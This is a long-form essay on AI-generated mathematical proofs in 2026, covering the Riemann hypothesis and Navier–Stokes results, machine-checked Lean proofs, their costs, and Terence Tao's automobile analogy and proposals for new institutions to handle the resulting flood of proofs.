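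Tao was relatively unworried about an incomprehensible proof, and events have mostly proved him right. But for the Riemann hypothesis, more than a hundred people volunteered, the author was available, and the company with the best model spent several days on the rewrite. Few of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October are likely to get that much help.

He did not say when he expected a proof. Hardly anyone expected one in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still put the date at around 2035.

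### Must people be able to understand a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. They say that you normally have to take a doctor's word that a drug works, but you can in principle check a mathematician's proof yourself, so your reason for believing the theorem doesn't depend on trusting anyone. This holds even though ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, because other mathematicians can follow the ideas and repair the errors. A formal proof, however, can be valid even if no one can follow it. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of such proofs should make mathematicians reconsider what they want a proof to be.

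De Toffoli and Duede's argument is weakest on trust. They accept that mathematicians already rely on each other for results outside their own fields. A number theorist who cites a 300-page paper without reading it trusts its author and referees. Someone who runs con-leche on Alpöge's proof has to trust only the checker and the computer, not Alpöge, Anthropic or any referee. In that respect, the Lean proof requires less trust in people than many published papers do.

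Knowing that the theorem is true is also worth something by itself. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Those results now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands why. One of them concerns a method for testing whether a number n is prime. In the 1970s Gary Miller showed that a limited set of trials is enough if the generalized hypothesis holds, and Eric Bach later showed that the trial values need go no higher than

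2(ln n)²

For a number with 100 digits, this is about 106,000. Before November, someone who ran all those trials had a proof only on the assumption that the generalized hypothesis was true. (Other methods could already prove that a number was prime without it.)

Hales and Avigad defended other views of mathematics on Tao's blog in October, before the Riemann proof, so neither was replying to the philosophers' article about it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization" are what matter to him. A machine-checked proof has that reliability whether or not anyone finds it enlightening. Hales himself once waited years for referees who in the end could not be certain. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, objects to a narrow view of what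 mathematicians do and finds the community's response to AI generally positive.

De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive about a proof's value than about what "proof" means. Mathematicians were already almost sure of the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain. By that measure, the release of 20 November gave them very little at first. But the ideas were in the code, so "empty" is misleading. Rubinstein, Naskręcki and others began extracting them within a day or two.

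### Navier–Stokes

The Riemann hypothesis was the second Millennium Prize problem that AI had helped to solve that autumn. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Hales lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup" among theorems with formal proofs. "Forced" means that an outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

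Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) had warned on Mastodon that a solution produced mainly by AI could contaminate the problem as "a source of further advances". He valued the problem for the new mathematics it could lead to. He did not think the answer would change weather forecasting or climate models, because engineers already understand what their simulations can and cannot do.

On the day OpenAI announced its solution, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released blowup results for several related equations. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that they built on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. AI had also contributed heavily to Alpöge and Buckmaster's arguments. Tao (2026) wrote that the two had spent weeks reworking these arguments into an acceptable form, then had to publish much earlier than planned. Buckmaster explained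 the main ideas to Tao by phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

Tao could then describe the strategy in a paragraph. The strategy is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow, whose slower motion amplifies each set just in time for the next. In November he could say only which fields the Riemann proof drew on. Both results had Lean proofs, but he could explain the flow result because two people had already spent weeks digesting it.

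The announcement set off a dispute about how much credit people and machines deserved. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's comparison with the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." It asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people say chess and Go have been.

Tao's fear that the problem would stop leading to new work has not come true so far. On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof of blowup without any outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no internal friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for the full Navier–Stokes equations, though Tao thought that paper still needed work before it counted as properly written. AI did much of this work too, so it is unclear how much is left for people who want to work on the problem themselves.

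### What did these proofs cost?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the cost of its proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and cost an estimated $300,000 at public prices. At that rate, the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof would cost roughly $400,000. That covers only writing the Lean code, not the search for the argument, failed approaches, Alpöge's time or training the model. The rate per line might also be quite different for a new proof.

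By a rough estimate, checking the proof cost less than a thousandth as much as writing it. Con-leche used 64 processor threads for just over three minutes, or about 3.5 thread-hours, and nanoda used about 37 thread-hours. At five cents per thread-hour, the two checks would cost about $2 together. Compiling the original code for 21 hours on a large cloud machine might add one or two hundred dollars. In First Proof's June round, by contrast, an expert's check of a typical ChatGPT answer cost about a hundred times as much as the answer.

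Tao's description of the cost of ideas as "almost zero" may still fit the ideas behind this proof. Claude may have taken only moments to suggest a chain with √X links. Almost all of the work went into turning that suggestion into a proof that Lean would accept, which took millions of lines of code.

The effort needed to understand the proof is harder to estimate. If each of a hundred volunteers gave only one day, they would have spent 100 person-days, compared with about 60 for First Proof's whole October meeting. Sernau's team spent several more days on the rewrite. A specialist who reads the compact version at 20 pages a day will need about 13 weeks, and many specialists will have to do this before the argument appears in a textbook.

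## The automobile analogy and the new institutions Tao proposes

More than a hundred people volunteered to work on the Riemann hypothesis proof, but most AI proofs will attract no volunteers. Tao has spent much of 2026 arguing that mathematics needs new institutions to handle AI proofs, usually by comparing AI to the car.

### Five posts about cars

Tao had already used the automobile analogy in a transcript that OpenAI published, where he said mathematicians were at an intermediate stage in which roads "are still built for people on horses". He set it out in full in his Mastodon thread of 18 March. He wrote that city streets were once narrow and suited people, horses and carriages. Cars, buses and trams were faster, but they clogged the streets and crowded out pedestrians. Cities then built freeways and railways for vehicles alone. Long journeys became quick, but the changes also brought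 sprawl, congestion, environmental damage and the loss of walkable neighbourhoods. People were slow to realise that faster cars and more demolition would not fix these problems, and that cities also needed planning and traffic rules so that pedestrians and drivers could share them.

The other posts apply this to mathematics. The table follows the summary in The Decoder.

| In the city | In mathematics |
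|---|---|
| Narrow old streets | Journals, conferences, mentoring, citations |
| Cars | AI-assisted proofs |
| What people gain by walking | Expertise, a map of the terrain, new research directions, instructive dead ends |
| Refitting cars for old streets | Improving AI until it writes papers that journals can publish |
| Freeways | Large challenges with machine-checked answers, and automatic libraries of rough proofs for people to refine |
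| Urban planning | A new discipline of "AI planning" |

Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a small example of what walking provides. In early November, van Doorn, a contributor to the Erdős problems site, posted partial progress he had made without AI on a 1981 problem. Later that day, Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, and the two went back and forth until van Doorn convinced him that it was sound. Tao came to understand the argument and van Doorn learned which step an expert might doubt, though neither had set out to do so.

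In his Stanford keynote, Tao called such by-products implicit goals. An AI system asked to prove a conjecture may do only that. Tao compared such systems to genies that grant wishes literally.

Students may lose the most if nobody "walks", meaning that nobody does mathematics without AI. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, quotes a student who used to be very motivated but no longer felt like making any effort, because a model could do everything from a prompt. Ranade's own generation couldn't quickly look up answers, so they had to challenge themselves, often with friends, and came to love the work by doing so. That is one teacher's experience, though, and learning without AI did not suit everyone. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow undergraduates who could follow new ideas but needed much longer than the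 top students, and almost all of them gave up on research.

### Faster cars, worse traffic

Tao extended the comparison at Stanford, saying that if engineers keep improving cars but leave the streets unchanged, traffic gets worse, and the network may even carry fewer people in total. Getting one person from A to B as fast as possible is a different problem from moving a whole population.

A standard formula for queues shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose reviewers can assess μ proofs a week on average, and λ arrive, at random times. If the time each assessment takes also varies randomly, the average wait from submission to verdict is

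1/(μ − λ) weeks

With μ = 5 and λ = 4, the wait is one week. If arrivals rise by 20%, to 4.8 a week, the wait is five weeks, and at 5 a week the queue grows without limit. Reviewers may also get through fewer proofs if each one is longer, as with the AI papers of 100 to 200 pages that people were posting on the Erdős site.

Tao would keep AI out of some parts of mathematics, just as cars are kept out of some places. "There are no cars in this room, and for good reason," he told the audience. He wants mathematicians to decide which parts of their subject will have unrestricted AI, which will have some, and which will be "pedestrian only".

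Two websites already differ in this way. The forum on the Erdős site welcomes certain kinds of AI contributions, while MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask and answer questions, has a much more restrictive policy. According to Tao, MathOverflow therefore gets few contributions from AI but has avoided the traffic jam. The Erdős site has had far more progress on its problems, but it also has a backlog of about twenty unassessed solutions.

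The policies are probably only part of the explanation. The Erdős site marks each problem as open or solved, which gives people a visible result to claim, and AI companies have used its list to show what their models can do. MathOverflow would be a less tempting target even if both sites had the same rules. A site that serves as a pedestrian zone for mathematics can also keep AI answers only off its own pages. It can't stop someone from copying a question, giving it to a model and posting the answer elsewhere.

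### What proofs and cars don't share

A car takes up road space whether or not the journey is useful, but a proof stored in a database takes up nobody's time unless someone has to read it. Having more proofs, even millions, therefore doesn't by itself cause congestion.

The Erdős site jammed because each submission required people to do something, and the scarce resource is experts' attention in the places where they have agreed to give it. Tao read out a typical submission, whose author had run several AI checks but did "not have time to verify every detail". The site could promise less and leave such claims unread until someone took an interest. That would end the jam, but some good proofs might go unnoticed.

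Roads also have a problem that economists call induced demand. When a city widens a road, the quicker journey attracts more drivers, and the road may end up almost as slow as before. Similarly, faster checking could encourage people to submit more proofs. Tao attributed the backlog on the Erdős site to a stronger model and the publicity around problem 1196, and checking had not become any faster there, so the backlog is not good evidence of this effect. A better test would be whether submissions rise after a service such as Palomar shortens the wait.

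Even if they did, the extra capacity would not be wasted. If the reviewers in the queue example double their capacity to 10 proofs a week and arrivals rise from 4 to 9, the wait is one week again. But the reviewers now assess 9 proofs a week instead of 4, and whether mathematics gains depends on how good the extra five are.

The analogy is weakest on who would do the planning. A city council can close a street by law, but no one has that kind of power over mathematics, and the Leiden Declaration could only make recommendations. Klowden and Tao see the competition to adopt AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each group gains by adopting it quickly, whatever the others do, even if all of them would be better off taking their time. Tao told the *New York Times* in September that "there are no rules any more" (Bumiller, 2026, *Why One of the World's Greatest Mathematicians Is on a 'War Footing'*).

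National academies might do some of the planning. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, drew attention to a report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The report's priorities include education and skills, independent verification and access to AI. But an academy can only advise. Each journal, library and website makes its own rules, and AI companies can publish a proof without using any of them.

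According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, critics of the thread replied that the analogy has limits and that mathematicians should concentrate on formal, objective analysis of AI instead of speculating about society. They were right about the limits. Formal analysis helps with some questions, such as how long a queue will get, but it can't determine how much mathematics students should still learn to do by hand.

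Sahai's essay may raise a more serious objection. In Tao's analogy, drivers reach a known destination faster but miss the view. But Sahai says the AI systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond routine arguments carried out quickly. Claude's suggestion of a chain with √X links in the Riemann proof is a good example. If AI keeps finding ideas like that, it will sometimes find ones that a mathematician working without it would miss, and people would then have to learn them.

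### Questions that suit machines

Tao thinks traditional mathematics may be able to absorb only a limited amount of AI, so he also wants new kinds of mathematics that can use as much AI as people can supply.

He had a model in the Polymath projects, about fifteen open collaborations that ran on blogs and wikis before modern AI. The best known, Polymath 8, began with Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, a bound he had not tried to reduce. The collaborators lowered it to 246 in about a year. (The twin prime conjecture would make it 2.) The task suited a crowd because there was one number to improve, any reduction counted, and people could work on one part without understanding the rest. But somebody had to moderate hundreds of comments and check every contribution by hand. Verification was already a bottleneck, and the projects gradually stopped.

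Tao's Equational Theories Project, which he started two years ago, had Lean do the checking. It concerns operations, which combine two things into one, as addition does with numbers. A law is an equation that an operation obeys for all inputs. Two familiar ones are

x ∗ y = y ∗ x (commutative)

(x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z) (associative)

The project took about 4,700 laws and asked, for each pair, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes about 22 million questions (4,700 × 4,700).

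One counterexample is enough to show that one algebraic law doesn't imply another, but showing that it does requires a proof. Commutativity, for example, doesn't imply associativity. If x ∗ y is the average of x and y, the operation is commutative, but (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 4 = 2 and 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 4) = 1. The law x ∗ y = x does imply associativity, because both sides of (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z) then equal x.

The questions are also related, so a single answer can settle many of them. An operation that obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,700 proves that none of the 1,000 implies any of the 3,700, which settles 3.7 million questions. And if law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C, so that question needs no separate proof.

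The participants finished in three months. Traditional theorem provers, which are not modern AI, settled about 95% of the questions and left roughly 1.1 million. Other methods raised the total to 99%, and about 100 very hard questions eventually needed people. A dashboard showed how many questions were still open. Typically, one person found an argument, another translated it into Lean, and a third automated it and tried it on all the other questions. Everything ended up in Lean, so contributors did not have to trust each other.

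Tao estimates that a graduate student could decide most of the questions in about an hour each. At that rate, 22 million questions would take around 11,000 years of full-time work. He says a leading AI model can now solve 99.9% of them with Lean proofs, but it takes 30 minutes on each one, so the full set would require more than 1,200 years of continuous running. He advises starting with the tools that use the fewest resources and saving human experts and the best AI for what is left. If the old provers cleared 95% of the questions, the model's share would fall to a twentieth.

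The 99.9% success rate is also weak evidence about the hardest cases. A 0.1% failure rate on 22 million questions means 22,000 failures, which could include all of the hundred that needed people.

This is the clearest case of Tao's freeway working. Nobody has to read 22 million proofs, because people mainly want the overall map and the hard cases. But he chose a very basic topic to fit the method, and mathematicians have long known that it suits machines. Venkatesh's *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* describes how American mathematicians in the early 1900s studied systems of axioms for their own sake. Interest faded by about 1930, then revived when electronic computers arrived, because the questions suited machines better than humans. One program later helped prove that a single equation is enough to define a group, a basic structure in algebra. The proof is about thirty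 lines long and very hard to follow, and Venkatesh says he could never use that definition in his course. It is unclear how much of the mathematics people care about could be organised like this.

### A cheat sheet for weak models

Tao then used the 22 million answers to set up a different kind of problem, the distillation challenge. Smaller AI models that anyone can download are right about 55% of the time when asked only whether an implication is true or false, hardly better than a coin toss. In the challenge, people write the equivalent of a one-page cheat sheet and add it to the model's instructions. After about three months, the best cheat sheets had raised the score to between 80% and 90%.

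That would still be a poor way to settle the original questions. At 90% accuracy, 2.2 million of the answers would be wrong, and nobody would know which. So in the second stage, contestants submit programs that can call the models within a limited budget and must produce a Lean proof or disproof.

Tao considers this a good place for unrestricted AI, since contestants can use any tools to write the cheat sheets without adding to anyone's refereeing work. The sheets may also help with digestion, because if one page of advice lets a weak model answer most of the questions correctly, a person can read it and perhaps learn which features of a law matter.

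### The incentive gap

Most open problems don't come in sets of 22 million, and people want to understand the answers. At Stanford, Tao said that the work of checking, tidying up and explaining results suffers from an "incentive gap". Mathematicians give most of the credit to whoever is first, so once someone has claimed a result, few others want to do this work. Someone who posts an unchecked AI proof takes the credit and leaves the rest as "someone else's problem".

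Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving a problem earns ten units of credit, and that finding the proof takes six months and explaining it takes two. The author earns 1.25 units a month over those eight months. Now suppose someone with an AI system claims the result in a day, and a good explanation earns only one unit. Anyone who spends two months writing it earns half a unit a month, so they would do better to look for another open problem. The explanation would have to earn 2.5 units to match the original rate.

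In the past, journals closed the gap by refusing badly explained papers. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known. If authors don't, journals reject the paper or ask for revisions, and the ideas stay out of the accepted literature until the authors comply. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty by leaving out proper attribution and splitting 372 results into 719 documents. The threat of rejection has little effect on a company that publishes on its own page and needs no academic credit.

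Some mathematicians have started cleaning up anyway. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to improve OpenAI's papers, which they said can be hard to understand and lack citations. Their invitation, *oai-math-revised*, also asked for reviewers in each subject. Whether anybody revises the papers on obscure results will be a useful test of the incentive gap, because famous results such as the Riemann hypothesis attract volunteers in any case.

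Others would rather change what earns credit. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, shares Thurston's view that the real product of mathematics is human understanding. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* that universities reward this understanding by giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Tao similarly suggested that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight.

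These proposals would narrow the gap, but somebody has to judge the explanations and insights, and Lean can't. First Proof needed expert reviewers to score exposition. A race to announce insights could also produce a flood of dubious insights, much as the race for solutions produced a flood of dubious proofs.

### Are good problems running out?

On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao warned that AI was mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He knew this would sound odd, since anyone can invent endless problems. He compared the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water although it is surrounded by ocean. Working out the 10^10^10th digit of π is an open problem, but nobody would expect to learn much from it. A good problem leads to other questions and is neither too easy nor hopeless with existing methods.

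The Erdős list shows how a stock of unsolved problems can shrink. Between the end of October 2025 and August 2026, the list grew by 112 problems, while the number listed as solved rose by 145. Some of those solutions were old ones that people had only just found. The added problems were old too, because Bloom was still cataloguing questions posed by Erdős, who died in 1996. The list is a special case, since living mathematicians continue to pose new problems.

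Whether good problems run out depends largely on how many new ones each solution suggests. Call that average k. If k is less than 1, a stock of N problems leads to

N/(1 − k)

solutions in all, and then the supply is gone. With 600 problems and k = 0.5, that is 1,200. If k is 1 or more, the supply can last forever, however fast people and machines solve them. In these terms, Tao's fear is that AI lowers k, because it skips the detours on which people notice new questions.

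The evidence so far is mixed. The AI counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture quickly led people to a stronger result and to a counterexample in another field, and Axiom soon extended the method behind the Riemann proof. But these were among the most closely studied AI results of the year, and a proof that nobody reads probably won't lead to new ideas.

Tao's second worry was that mathematicians can no longer tell where to look for good problems. In the same thread, he wrote that no clear frontier separates what AI can solve from what it can't. He blamed the speed of change and the companies' refusal to disclose their failures. The complaint about disclosure is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI and Epoch AI have reported attempts as well as successes.

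He also described a danger to open science. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may then stop sharing promising ideas. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) likewise sees protecting the ideas of graduate students and postdocs as a responsibility of the whole profession.

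Mathematicians have always competed and kept secrets. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years and told hardly anyone. But most could safely talk about their work, because a rival who heard about a promising approach needed months or years to catch up. If an AI agent needs only hours, sharing becomes much riskier, especially for a student with just one good idea.

Another objection is that a solution doesn't stop anyone from thinking about the problem. Mathematicians admired the later proofs of Szemerédi's theorem even though the first proof had settled the question, and Tao accepts that knowing a theorem is true can inspire other proofs. But he expects fewer people to look for them, mainly because of the incentive gap.

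People could also pose more problems. A new problem has no record of failed attempts, as a famous one does, but mathematicians can make it more useful by explaining why it matters. *AIM* (Colbrook, 2026) presents a public list of open problems in applied mathematics, meant particularly for students and early-career researchers. Each problem comes with a precise statement, a motivation and references. The risk is that such a list suits AI companies just as well, as Bloom's did.

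### "Math 2.0"

Tao gathered these ideas in a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 papers. He had planned it more than a year earlier as a talk on machine-assisted proof, but says recent events changed it significantly. He called the old system, which mathematicians had built for a time when proofs were scarce, "Math 1.0". In "Math 2.0", AI tools would help sustain the mathematical community, and people's understanding would guide how others apply mathematics to the real world.

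Tao was more hopeful about the supply of problems than he had been in September. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive spending on computing, and he expects the frontier to keep expanding because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to their difficulty. This doesn't contradict the warning about drinking water, because an endless supply of hard problems may still contain few that teach people anything.

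It could be difficult to tell whether Math 2.0 is succeeding. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, imagines two futures. In the golden age, AI helps a new generation of scientists develop their own expertise. In the dark age, scientific output still rises spectacularly for a while, but at the expense of independent human work. The number of solved problems would rise in both, so universities would learn more by counting the young mathematicians who can explain a recent result and pose a good question about it.

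They would also have to teach differently. Tao said at Stanford that nobody yet knew how education should change. He would give less weight to correct answers, since AI can now solve almost any homework or exam question, and more to presentations, projects and discussion. He liked a Harvard experiment in which a whole class worked together on a prompt to get an AI to pass their final exam. One team wrote test questions, another drafted prompts, a third evaluated the results and a fourth coordinated the work. With the final prompt, the AI solved about half of an exam from two years before. A current model would need much less help, so the next class would need a harder exam.
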